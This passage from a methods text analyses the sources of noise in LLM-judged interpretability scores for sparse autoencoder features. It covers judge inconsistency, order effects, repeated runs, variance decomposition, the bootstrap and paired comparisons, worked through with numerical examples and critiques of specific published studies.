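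With 20 items and one call each, the score has a standard error of √(0.160/20) = 0.089. Making five calls per item lowers it to √(0.140/20) = 0.084, while using the same 100 verdicts on 100 different items lowers it to 0.040. Repetition matters even less for the mean over the 200 features of the running example, because the features vary. If the judge's verdicts were also coin flips on 10% of those items, unlimited repetition would lower the standard error from 0.0094 to 0.0090.

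An evaluator can estimate the within-item variance by running the judge twice on the same items. The two calls disagree about item i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average within-item variance is half the overall disagreement rate. The coin-flip example would show 5% disagreement. The 1.5% disagreement that Kaplan found corresponds to a within-item variance of 0.0075, which would be only 5% of the total variance for a score of 0.80.

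Measurements from complete evaluations support this. Ayyagari found that chatbot rankings were imprecise mainly because of the choice of prompts, not the judge's inconsistency. In Kaplan's comparisons, the classifier accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability, and much of the rest came from randomness in the models being tested. Recorded SAE activations don't have that randomness, so the judge's share could be larger in a detection test. Repeating judgments makes most sense when new items are unavailable, for example when a feature fires only six times in the corpus sample.

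Averaging the repeated verdicts reduces this noise more than taking a majority vote. If each verdict is a fair coin flip, the majority of 11 has a variance of 0.25, the same as a single verdict, while the average of 11 has a variance of 0.023. Yagubyan found that a majority vote took 11 trials on average to match the verdict from all 50 trials with 95% probability.

### Wording, order and lists of items

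For ten of the questions, Yagubyan also gave both judges a second prompt with the same meaning but different framing. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Each majority came from only 20 trials, so when the answers were closely matched, some of these verdicts could have changed even with the original prompt. Repeating the 20 trials with the original prompt would have shown how often that happens.

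The judge's instructions affect how readily it answers yes. Jin and colleagues tell it not to be "overly specific" when interpreting the description, which encourages more yes answers. In their printed detection prompt, Paulo and colleagues ask which texts have the feature, but then tell the judge to return 1 if the sentence is "correctly labeled", which fits fuzzing better than detection. The paraphrase test by van der Ben and colleagues doesn't cover such effects, because they reworded the descriptions and not the instructions.

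A more lenient prompt shifts the scores of many features at once, so its effect belongs to C, the variance of shared shifts. If two designs share a prompt, much of the shift cancels in the comparison. It won't cancel completely if the designs write different kinds of descriptions. For instance, leniency might add many false alarms for vague descriptions but few for narrow ones.

The effect of order also varies between judges. In Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Ayyagari, however, swapped the two answers for one judge and found nearly the same flip rate (2.86% against 2.89%) and the same overall winner.

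A detection judge usually sees a list of texts: five shuffled texts per prompt in the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, 14 in SAEBench. The judge writes its answers one after another, so an early answer can influence later ones. If b items share a prompt and the correctness of any two of their verdicts has a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the score = (V/m) × [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.1 between verdicts in the same list would multiply the variance by 1.4 for lists of five and by 2.3 for lists of 14. The 14 verdicts would then carry about as much information as six independent ones. The correlation can also be negative, for example if the judge adjusts its later answers so that about half of the texts are marked active. A negative correlation might explain the small spread of van der Ben and colleagues' detection scores.

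Reshuffling the list for every repetition turns an order effect into noise that averages out. With a fixed order, scores would vary less between repetitions, but averaging them would not remove the order effect.

Unreadable answers can also change a score. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the program could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's free-text answers, and Ayyagari then made the judges answer in a fixed format. In a detection test, one unreadable answer can leave a whole list of items without verdicts. Counting those items as wrong lowers the score, while dropping them may remove the harder lists.

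### How judge errors shrink a difference

Random errors also bring the scores of good and bad descriptions closer together. Suppose an ideal reader of a description would be right on a share a of the items, and the judge reverses the ideal reader's answer with probability e, regardless of the item. The expected score is then

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

The judge's errors therefore multiply a true gap between two designs by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.1, a gap of 0.030 becomes 0.024. The number of features needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the team needs 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many features if the spread of scores stays the same. In the running example, the spread falls slightly because the errors also shrink the true differences between features, so the factor is about 1.4 for two separate evaluations.

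Averaging repeated verdicts doesn't restore the gap, since every call has the same expected score, but a majority vote restores some of it if errors are independent between calls. With three calls, an error rate of 0.1 falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and the observed gap rises to 0.028. But this triples the number of verdicts, and adding more features would still take fewer verdicts. If the judge makes the same error on an item in every call, a majority vote has no effect.

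Judges may also make more errors in one direction than the other. For balanced accuracy, the factor then becomes 1 − u − v, where u is the share of the ideal reader's yes answers that the judge marks as no, and v is the share of the ideal reader's no answers that the judge marks as yes.

All of this assumes that the judge makes errors equally often for both designs. Suppose two designs both have a true score of 0.80, but the second produces longer descriptions, which raise the judge's error rate from 0.10 to 0.12. The expected scores are then 0.740 and 0.728, a gap of 0.012 caused entirely by the judge's errors. Testing more features would make this gap look more certain without removing it.

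### Swapping the judge

Adding a second judge can reveal errors that repeated calls to the same judge can't. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, nine of twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two. However, the judges' scores were biased in different directions, so repeating calls to one judge "sharpens a biased estimate".

Ayyagari tested 15 expected orderings of pairs of chatbots. Twelve held in every repetition with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held with every judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges disagreed on the order of 18 to 29% of model pairs, although a length limit had cut off some of the answers they judged.

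The effect of swapping the judge model depends on the metric. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges give lower scores, even on detection and fuzzing. Llama 70b and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores for the same descriptions, but Claude gave higher simulation scores on average. Simulation scores from the two judges are therefore not comparable.

Jin and colleagues, whose method is C²R, scored features from five kinds of SAE with GPT-5-mini and then again with GPT-5. They correlated the two judges' scores for each kind of SAE.

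| SAE | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Change | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C²R | 0.9239 | 0.9218 | −0.0021 | 0.94 |
| Batch TopK | 0.9208 | 0.9161 | −0.0047 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9196 | 0.9153 | −0.0043 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9120 | 0.9031 | −0.0089 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.8762 | 0.8735 | −0.0027 | 0.94 |

The five means stayed in the same order across judges. Jin and colleagues infer this consistency from the correlations, but a correlation within one kind of SAE doesn't change when one judge's scores all shift by the same amount, so it is not evidence that the order held. If GPT-5 had scored every C²R feature exactly 0.01 lower than GPT-5-mini did, the correlation for C²R would have been 1, but C²R would have fallen from first place to third.

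The shifts in the table range from 0.0021 to 0.0089, a spread more than twice the original gap of 0.0031 between the top two methods. That gap happened to grow to 0.0057. Shifts of this size could change the order of the top three methods, but they are too small to close plain TopK's deficit of nearly 0.05.

Switching judges would change a small gap between methods even if neither judge scored systematically higher. If both judges' scores have standard deviation s and correlation r, the difference between their scores for one feature has standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.9 and s = 0.08, which is plausible for 15 items and a mean of 0.92, this is 0.036. Over 128 features, the mean would typically shift by 0.036/√128 = 0.003, and the gap between two SAEs by about 0.0045. Two judges whose scores correlate at 0.9 could therefore rank the top two methods in opposite orders.

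*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions from 250 features with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then rescored them with GPT-5.6 Sol, on two metrics other than detection. The output score measures whether a description covers the tokens that become more likely when the researchers amplify the feature. The functional score rates, from 1 to 5, an explanation of how the feature's inputs relate to its effects. The judges agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score, with Pearson correlations of 0.78 and 0.71.

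When most descriptions pass, two judges can agree often by chance. With DeepSeek as judge, 80% of the features met all the criteria. Two judges that each passed a random 80% would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the features, so the observed agreement of 80.4% is modestly better than chance. The judges' output scores differed by a mean absolute difference of 0.129. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 0.389 over an earlier method on this score, which is too large for differences of that size to explain. A lead of 0.02 could disappear with a different judge, depending on the average signed difference between the judges for each method, which a mean absolute difference doesn't show.

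A better check is to calculate the gap between the two designs separately for each judge, on the same features and items, and report both gaps with their standard errors.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Two judges can share an error, so some evaluators also compare the judge with people. In the study by Jin and colleagues, three annotators repeated the procedure on 30 features, with 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between the resulting feature scores was only 0.74. The correlation can be this low because most scores are close to 1, so a few mismatches (2.7% of 450 is about 12) are enough to reorder the features.

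Human labels can also correct the scores. The recorded activations already show which texts activate the feature, so what people supply is the verdict that a careful reader of the description would give. One correction uses the judge for all items and people for a random subset:

corrected score = judge's score on all items + (people's score − judge's score) on the labelled items

If the judge's verdict on correctness differs from the human verdict for a share d of the items, the correction adds a variance of at most d/k, where k is the number of labelled items. The correction assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the whole test and that the human verdicts are right, but it assumes nothing about which items the judge gets wrong. Labels from many features are more useful than the same number from a few, because the judge's errors on one description tend to repeat.

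In the running example, 200 labels with a mismatch rate of d = 0.10 would add a standard error of √(0.10/200) = 0.022, more than twice the original 0.0094. Reducing the added error to 0.0094 would take over 1,100 labels. Correcting the gap between two designs requires separate labels for each, and 200 labels per design would add a standard error of 0.032 to a gap of perhaps 0.02. Even a mismatch rate of 2.7% and 450 labels would leave a standard error of 0.008, more than twice the gap between the top two methods in the table.

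A cheaper correction assumes that the judge reverses verdicts at the same rate e for both designs:

corrected gap = observed gap / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.1, the correction divides an observed gap of 0.024 by 0.8, which brings it back to 0.030. With 200 labels, the uncertainty in e adds a standard error of only 0.0016 to the corrected gap. The correction gives a better estimate of the gap's size, but it doesn't make the gap easier to distinguish from zero, because dividing by 0.8 also makes the existing standard error 1.25 times as large.

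Its accuracy depends on the two designs having equal error rates, which is hard to check with a small sample. It would take thousands of labels per design to distinguish an error rate of 0.10 from one of 0.12, the difference that produced the false gap of 0.012 above. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots cancel in a comparison if they are the same on both sides. This is true when they shift both scores by the same amount, but random errors still shrink the gap, and the judge may make different errors on two designs whose outputs differ in style.

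Kaplan cites Feng and colleagues (2026), who calibrate an imperfect judge to certify that a model's failure rate is below a set tolerance. Because the tolerance is fixed in advance, the judge's error rate directly affects whether the model passes. In a comparison of two designs, an error rate that is the same for both mostly changes the size of the gap between them, and the labels are most useful for checking whether the rate is the same.

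## Estimating run-to-run variance

The formulas in the last two sections need values for F, D, V and C, which an evaluator rarely knows in advance. The most direct way to measure their combined effect is to run the evaluation several times and see how much the results vary. This variation depends on what changes between runs, so the evaluator has to decide that first.

### Choosing what to redraw

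A claim about a method usually covers more than the features and texts of one run. If a team says that prompt B gives better descriptions than prompt A for an SAE, readers will expect this to hold for other features of that SAE and other examples of each feature. Each repetition should resample whatever the claim is meant to generalize over, in this case features and examples, and keep everything else fixed.

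| Claim | Redraw in each run | Keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This description scores 0.9 | Test items, judge's answers | Feature, description, judge |
| Prompt B beats prompt A on these 50 features | Examples, descriptions, test items, judge's answers | The 50 features, SAE, judge |
| Prompt B beats prompt A on this SAE | Features, corpus sample, examples, descriptions, test items, judge's answers | SAE, judge, type of text |
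| Training method B gives clearer SAEs than method A | The SAEs themselves (by retraining) and everything sampled from them | Language model, judge, type of text |

Redrawing too little between runs makes the spread too small for the claim, while redrawing too much adds irrelevant noise. For example, someone who wants to steer a model with 50 known features doesn't need to know how scores vary over the rest of the SAE.

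The procedure is then:

1. List the random choices that the claim should hold across.
2. Give each of them its own random seed, so that it can vary while the others stay fixed.
3. Run the whole evaluation R times with new seeds, saving the features, texts, descriptions and verdicts.
4. Compute the mean score of each run, and the standard deviation s of the R means.

This s estimates the standard error of a score from a single run, and the average of all R runs has a standard error of s/√R. Caching can spoil the procedure. If the program stores the SAE's activations during the first run, every later run reuses the same corpus sample, whatever its seed. Chanin turned activation caching off for this reason when he repeated the evaluations in *SAEBench*. He estimates that the model calls for the automated interpretability part, with five runs on each of four SAEs, cost only about $30.

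### Running a design against itself

In a null comparison, the evaluator computes the gap between two runs of the same design as if they were different designs. The true gap is zero, so any observed gap is noise. If the runs are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the gap has standard deviation σ√2. Five runs can be paired in ten ways, but the ten gaps contain no more information than the five run means.

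The null comparison has to match the real comparison in everything except the difference in design. If the real comparison scores both designs on the same features, the null comparison must also score both of its runs on the same features. If the team scored one design in March and the other in May, two null runs on the same afternoon would differ too little. The method works for any statistic, including those with no simple formula for the standard error, such as the share of features on which one design scores higher. It also exposes some programming errors, such as one that tends to give the first run a higher score.

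One test in Chanin's audit amounts to a null comparison. He shuffled the rows of an SAE's decoder, the matrix that rebuilds the model's activations from the features. The features still fire as before, and SAEBench's automated interpretability score depends only on when they fire, so the shuffled SAE should score the same as the original. Over three runs with 200 features each, both averaged 0.790. The standard deviation was 0.010 for the original and 0.005 for the shuffled SAE. Both numbers estimate the same spread, so the twofold difference between them suggests that three runs are too few to measure it well.

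### Five seeds on four SAEs

Chanin's main test used the default of 1,000 features and five seeds on each of four public SAEs. Two of them belong to Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Chanin drew new features at random for each run in one version of the test and used the same 1,000 features for all five runs in the other. The table gives the mean score over the five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

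| SAE | New features in each run | Same features in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 65k features | 0.839 (0.004) | 0.846 (0.002) |
| Gemma Scope, 16k features | 0.820 (0.003) | 0.829 (0.003) |
| GPT-2 small, 32k features | 0.868 (0.003) | 0.867 (0.002) |
| Llama Scope, 32k features | 0.860 (0.004) | 0.858 (0.003) |

Five seeds are too few to estimate reliably how much of the noise comes from choosing features. Subtracting the variance with fixed features from the variance with new ones gives 0.004² − 0.002² = 0.000012 on the 65k SAE, or three quarters of the total, but zero on the 16k SAE. If the run means are normally distributed, (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs (R = 5), this puts the true standard deviation σ between about 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate s, with 95% confidence. On the 65k SAE, that is 0.002 to 0.012 with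 new features and 0.001 to 0.006 with fixed ones. Even if the two true values were equal, the first estimate would be at least twice the second about one time in ten.

Pooling the four SAEs helps a little. The average variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.0035 with new features and 0.0025 with fixed ones, but chance would still produce a ratio this large about one time in ten. Twenty runs would narrow the interval for a single SAE's standard deviation to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate.

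The fixed features are one random sample of 1,000, so their average should be close to the average over new samples. With the pooled values above, the two averages would typically differ by about 0.003, but on the Gemma SAEs they differ by 0.007 and 0.009. Either the choice of features matters more than the standard deviations suggest, or the fixed-feature runs differed from the others in some other way.

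Chanin attributes the spread with fixed features to the judge's variance alone. However, SAEBench also picks some of the explainer's examples and ten of the 14 test windows at random, and the explainer may write a new description in each run. A new seed changes these too unless the code holds them fixed, and a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't. At a mean score of 0.84, independent verdicts on new windows would give a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16/14,000) = 0.003. If only the judge's inconsistency varied, and it made up 16% of the verdict variance, as in the earlier coin-flip example, the standard deviation would be about 0.001. The observed values of 0.002 and 0.003 are closer to the first figure, although correlated verdicts within a prompt could also raise them. Comparing the saved test windows from two runs would show whether the windows change.

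The runs with 200 features offer a check on square-root scaling. Going from 1,000 features to 200 should multiply the standard deviation by √5, from 0.003 to 0.007 on the 16k SAE. The observed 0.010 looks high, but with three runs the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling it with the 0.005 from the shuffled SAE gives 0.008, which is close to the prediction. If new seeds caused large shifts shared by all features, the standard deviation would have fallen less as the number of features grew.

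### Crossed and nested designs

To separate the sources of variance, the evaluator needs a suitable layout of repetitions. In a crossed design, every run includes every feature, and the features in a run share something, such as a corpus sample or random seed. In a nested design, each feature has its own repetitions, so the first repetition for one feature has no connection to the first repetition for another.

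Here is a small invented example of a crossed design, with four features scored in the same three draws.

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The calculation splits the squared deviations from the overall mean of 0.80 into three parts, then divides each by its degrees of freedom to get a mean square:

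- Features: 3 × (0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.075. With 3 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 0.025.
- Draws: 4 × (0.05² + 0² + 0.05²) = 0.020. With 2 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 0.010.
- Residual: the squared deviations of all twelve scores add up to 0.110, which leaves 0.015. With 6 degrees of freedom, the mean square is 0.0025.

Residual noise also inflates the mean squares for features and draws, so the calculation subtracts it before dividing by the number of scores behind each mean:

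feature variance = (0.025 − 0.0025)/3 = 0.0075

draw variance = (0.010 − 0.0025)/4 = 0.0019

residual variance = 0.0025

In the notation used so far, the feature variance is F, the draw variance is C, and the residual contains D + V/m. The ICC for a single score is 0.0075/(0.0075 + 0.0019 + 0.0025) = 0.63. The consistency ICC, which leaves out the draw variance, is 0.0075/(0.0075 + 0.0025) = 0.75.

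If the same twelve scores came from a nested design, the order of each feature's three scores would be arbitrary, so the column means would be meaningless. The calculation would then combine the draw and residual parts into a single within-feature variance of 0.035/8 = 0.0044, giving an ICC of 0.61. To separate D from V/m, the evaluator needs another level of nesting, with several descriptions per feature and at least two independent sets of test items per description.

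Retrained SAEs also form a nested design, since each training run belongs to one training method. Chanin compared four variants of one type of SAE, trained each with three seeds, and scored nine snapshots from each run. For the automated interpretability score, he attributed 16% of the variance to the variants, 11% to training seeds and 72% to differences between snapshots. Noise alone can produce some variation between variants, so he simulated the same layout with random numbers. The variants' share exceeded 5% in about 20% of the simulations and exceeded 10% in about 2%.

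Chanin's simulation assumes that training seeds have no effect. If they do, equally good variants will still have different averages, because each average rests on only three seeds. The variants' share then has to exceed a third of the seeds' share. The automated interpretability score meets this condition (16% against 11/3 = 3.7%), but the ratio is barely large enough for significance at the 5% level. Another SAEBench metric, for how well an SAE can remove a spurious correlation from a classifier, does not meet it at one of its settings. There the variants account for 15% and the seeds for 68%, so seeds alone would produce about 23%. Under the simulation, that 15% would count as weak evidence of a difference between variants, which overstates the evidence.

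### Random-effects models

Real data are seldom as tidy as the table of four features. Some features don't fire in some corpus samples, and there may be five or six sources of variation. A random-effects model handles such data by writing each score as a sum of unknown deviations. For features i and draws j:

score = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the feature's deviation, bⱼ is the deviation shared by all features in a draw, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining deviation. The model treats each kind of deviation as a random sample from a normal distribution centered on zero, and fitting the model gives estimates of those distributions' variances.

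Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is the usual way to estimate these variances. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed scores most probable, but it treats the estimated mean as exact, so its variance estimates are too small. For five repeated scores, for example, it divides the sum of squared deviations by five rather than four. REML avoids this by using only differences between scores, which don't depend on μ. On a complete table like the one above, REML gives the same answers as the hand calculation unless the hand calculation produces negative variances, in which case REML sets those to zero and adjusts the rest.

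### What share of the variance comes from the pipeline?

Van der Ben and colleagues used REML to compare how much variance the pipeline choices and SAE type explain. According to their text, draws account for 59% of the variance of simulation scores on Pythia and SAE type for less than 7%, but their appendix table gives 50% and 2%. Both pairs of figures are consistent with their conclusion that pipeline choices matter more than SAE type, which they report for every metric and both models.

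This decomposition has several problems. The published equation is a sum of deviations for feature, corpus, draw, explainer and SAE type, with no residual and no interactions. If scores followed it exactly, a new draw would shift every feature by the same amount, so the order of the features and the list of the ten best would never change. In the reported ranking results, they do change. The equation also lacks a term for paraphrases, which appear in the table. The table's five shares add up to about 100%, leaving no room for differences between features or for residual noise.

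The data are only partly crossed, because each experiment changes one choice and keeps the others at their defaults. The results therefore can't show, for instance, whether the choice of draw matters more on Wikipedia than on the Pile. Each factor also has few levels: four corpora, five draws, two explainers, four wordings and three SAE types. A standard deviation estimated from two explainers has a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. Yet the table gives the explainer's share of simulation variance on Pythia as 5%, with an interval from 4% to 7%. An interval this narrow can describe the uncertainty for these two explainers on other features, but not for explainers in general.

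### Single scores and averages

As the detection scores showed, single scores can vary a lot between draws while their average hardly moves. The opposite can also happen. In the example with four features, the shared draw effect accounts for 0.0019 of a total variance of 0.0119, or 16%. Now suppose that the same variances apply to an evaluation of 200 features in a single draw. The variance of the mean is

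(0.0075 + 0.0025)/200 + 0.0019 = 0.00195

The draw effect now makes up 97% of it.

The published decomposition seems to mix the variance of single features' scores across conditions with the variance of averages. Only the variance of averages can be computed for SAE type, because the features of different SAEs can't be matched with each other. Combining the variance of single features' scores in the four pipeline experiments (about 0.107 for corpora, 0.13 for draws, and 0.014 each for explainers and paraphrases) with the variance of the three SAE averages (0.006) gives shares close to the published simulation shares on Pythia. The match is looser for detection.

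Van der Ben and colleagues report mean scores for each condition, which allow a fairer comparison. The table below shows their published shares for Pythia next to the standard deviation of the mean scores across conditions.

| What changes | Simulation: share | Simulation: SD of means | Detection: share | Detection: SD of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 0.060 | 60% | 0.014 |
| Draw | 50% | 0.239 | 20% | 0.007 |
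| Explainer | 5% | 0.009 | 11% | 0.004 |
| Paraphrase | 4% | 0.017 | 8% | 0.005 |
| SAE type | 2% | 0.077 | 1% | 0.012 |

For detection, SAE type has a share of only 1% but changes the average score almost as much as the corpus does, and more than the draw, the explainer or the wording. For simulation, it changes the average more than anything except the draw. These standard deviations are rough because each SAE was scored on its own sample of about 250 features, which alone would make the detection means vary by about 0.006 and the simulation means by about 0.02. Still, they don't support the idea that SAE type has a negligible effect on average scores.

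The same issue affects Cohen's d, which van der Ben and colleagues use to compare SAE types. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of single-feature scores. The largest effect on Pythia is −0.44, between the Matryoshka and standard SAEs on simulation, which they class as small to medium. With about 250 features per SAE, the standard error of d is about 0.09, so feature sampling alone is very unlikely to produce this difference. Variation between draws might produce it, given how much the simulation averages moved from one draw to another.

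The comparison of SAE types on Apertus shows how an unrecorded change between runs can look like an effect of the method. The BatchTopK SAE has a mean detection score of 0.700, while the other two have 0.619 and 0.618. But BatchTopK scored 0.617 in the explainer experiment, the unexplained outlier mentioned earlier. The gap of 0.08 between SAE types may therefore come from whatever differed between the two experiments. Comparing BatchTopK with itself under both sets of conditions would have revealed this.

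### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test an evaluation before interpreting its scores. The researcher runs the evaluation several times, varying only one factor, then computes the ICC and the overlap of the top-k lists. The default factor is the draw, because redrawing takes the fewest resources. The evaluation passes if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap is at least twice the level expected by chance. If either value is too low, Van der Ben and colleagues advise against using the metric to compare results across papers, or at least urge caution, unless the papers standardize their methods.

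Both criteria concern individual features, so they don't reliably show whether a comparison of averages is sound. Detection on Pythia fails the ICC criterion for draws even though its average is steady. An evaluation can also pass the ICC criterion with an unsteady average. Suppose the feature variance is 0.01, the residual variance is 0.002, and the variance of shared shifts is 0.0004. The ICC is 0.81, but the average varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.02, enough to hide many of the gaps that papers report. Reporting the standard deviation of the run means as well would make the check useful for comparing methods without requiring more runs.

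They also offer a reporting checklist that covers the corpus, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. It doesn't include the judge, which was the same model in all of their experiments. Changing the judge can shift the scores of different designs by different amounts, so the checklist should also include the judge's name and version.

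### The bootstrap over features

With only one run, an evaluator can still estimate the noise from sampling features by using the bootstrap, which treats the sampled features as a stand-in for the whole SAE. From a run with 200 features, the evaluator draws 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes their average score. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error of the run's average score.

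For an average, the bootstrap gives almost exactly s/√n, so it adds little. It is more useful for medians, ratios and other statistics without a simple formula. Each time the program draws a feature, it must include all of that feature's scores. If it resampled the 4,000 verdicts of the running example individually, it would treat twenty verdicts on one description as if they came from twenty different features, and the standard error would usually be too small.

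The bootstrap works less well for lists of top features, where a small change in one score can replace one feature with another. Van der Ben and colleagues report a fuzzing lift of 6.2 between draws on Pythia, with a bootstrap interval from 3.46 to 5.72, which doesn't contain the estimate. They attribute this to the skewed distribution of the overlaps and recommend relying on the interval. But the five draws form only ten pairs, and each draw appears in four of them, so the interval is not very dependable either.

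A shift that affects a whole run is present in every bootstrap sample, so the bootstrap standard error doesn't include it. With the variances from the four-feature example, bootstrapping 200 features in one draw would give a standard error of √(0.01/200) = 0.007. The true value is √0.00195 = 0.044, about six times as large.

### Effects shared by a whole run

Only repeated runs can reveal such effects, and only if the runs differ in whatever causes them. Chanin's three runs with 200 features on the 16k SAE averaged 0.790, while his five runs with 1,000 features on the same SAE averaged 0.820. He attributes the lower scores of the 200-feature runs to their reduced configuration. But the only reduction he mentions for automated interpretability is the number of features, and a smaller random sample doesn't have a lower expected average. The gap of 0.030 is about five standard errors, so something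 other than the seed probably changed between the two batches. For example, the provider may have updated the judge.

Chanin also compared his results with the public SAEBench scores for the same SAE. He describes the differences as well within the standard deviation between seeds, but the automated interpretability scores, 0.828 on SAEBench and 0.820 on average in his runs, differ by more than twice that standard deviation. With only five seeds, this difference could be chance, or it could come from a small shift between the two teams' setups.

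Spreading the work over several runs reduces these effects. If each of R runs scores n new features, the average over all runs has

variance = (F + D + V/m)/(nR) + C/R

In the running example, with the values assumed earlier for D and C, the sum in brackets is 0.020 and C is 0.0001. A single run of 200 features has a standard error of 0.014. With 1,000 features, the standard error falls to 0.011, but the run requires 20,000 verdicts. Five separate runs of 40 features each also give 0.011 but require only 4,000 verdicts, as many as the single run of 200. The spread of the five runs' means also gives a direct but rough estimate of the standard error.

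Estimating variance from repeated runs works only if each run freshly samples whatever causes the scores to shift. If five runs use the same corpus sample, or the same rule for picking ranks from each feature's list of examples, their scores will shift together. Similarly, if the provider updates the judge after the last run, all five runs will have used the old version. When comparing two designs, the evaluator can also reduce such effects by scoring both designs in every run with the same corpus sample and judge, so that a shift common to both cancels in the difference.

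## Comparing two designs on the same features

Scoring two designs on the same features cancels more than the shifts shared by a whole run. It also removes anything else the two scores have in common, such as how easy each feature is to describe. For two scores A and B, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

This follows from squaring the difference between the two scores' deviations from their means. The covariance is the average product of those deviations. It is positive if features that score high under one design also tend to score high under the other, and zero if the two designs use separate random features.

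### What sharing removes

In the running example, the observed scores under the old prompt have a variance of 0.0175, of which 0.0100 comes from true differences between features and 0.0075 from the test items. The new prompt's effect varies between features with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its scores have a variance of 0.0200. If the team tests the prompts on separate sets of 200 features, the two variances add when it compares the scores. If it tests both on the same 200, the scores under the two prompts have a covariance of 0.0100.

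| The two designs share | Variance of the difference per feature | Standard error over 200 features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0375 | 0.0137 |
| Features | 0.0175 | 0.0094 |
| Features and test items | 0.0100 | 0.0071 |

An observed gain of 0.02 is 1.5 standard errors with separate features, 2.1 with shared features and 2.8 with shared features and items. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the item noise in the two scores, because a text that is hard to judge from one description is often hard to judge from the other. If both descriptions always led to correct verdicts on the same items, only the variation in the prompt's effect would remain, and the standard error would be 0.0035.

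When both designs' scores have variance s² and correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r). The ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues measured give a rough idea of r. For detection on Pythia, the ICC was 0.18 when the texts changed, so sharing only the features would reduce the standard error of the difference by less than a tenth. It was 0.82 when the texts stayed the same and only the wording of the description changed, and a correlation that high would cut the standard error by more than half. If features differ little in how well the explainer can describe them, most of the benefit of pairing comes from sharing the test texts. Those texts must exclude any example that either explainer saw.

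A comparison of two prompts or two explainers can also use the same examples for both. If separate draws add a variance of 0.0025 to each design, as assumed earlier, they add 0.0050 to the variance of the difference. Sharing the examples removes the part of that variance that affects both descriptions alike. A comparison of two selection methods can't share examples, because the methods differ in which examples they choose.

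Scoring both designs with the same judge and corpus sample also reduces noise. If the shared shifts have a standard deviation of 0.01 per run, as assumed earlier, scoring the designs in separate runs would raise the paired standard error from 0.0094 to 0.017.

Showing both designs' test items in the same random order also cancels much of the effect of an item's position. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) studied SAEs for a model that predicts protein structures. The judge had to find the one window out of five that didn't belong, and its accuracy rose from 0.28 when that window came first to 0.40 when it came last.

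### Counting features instead of verdicts

The running example has 4,000 verdicts per design. If they were independent, the standard error of the mean would be √(0.80 × 0.20/4,000) = 0.0063. It is actually 0.0094, because the twenty verdicts on each feature share a description and so tend to be right or wrong together. Their correlation is 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625, the share of the verdict variance that comes from differences between features. This multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + 19 × 0.0625 = 2.2, so the 4,000 verdicts provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones. With 200 items per feature, the multiplier would be 13.

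Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for paired differences that takes clusters into account. Let d(c,i) be the difference between the two designs' verdicts on item i of feature c (1 if only the new design's is right, −1 if only the old one's is, 0 otherwise), and let N be the total number of items. Then

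clustered standard error = (1/N) × √( Σ over c of [ Σ over i of (d(c,i) − d̄) ]² )

The inner sum adds up a feature's deviations before squaring them, so errors that point the same way reinforce each other. If each of n features has m items, the inner sum is m times the deviation of that feature's average difference d(c), and N is nm, so the m cancels:

clustered standard error = √( Σ over c of [d(c) − d̄]² ) / n

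This is almost exactly s/√n, calculated from one average difference per feature. An evaluator can therefore average each feature's verdicts, then apply the ordinary formula to the n averages. If features have different numbers of items, the first version gives more weight to those with more items, which is rarely appropriate for a claim about the average feature.

Ignoring clusters can greatly understate the standard error. Miller analysed Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, and found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one, which treats questions as independent. The ratio was 1.9 on a mathematics test with each problem translated into several languages, and only 1.1 on another reading test.

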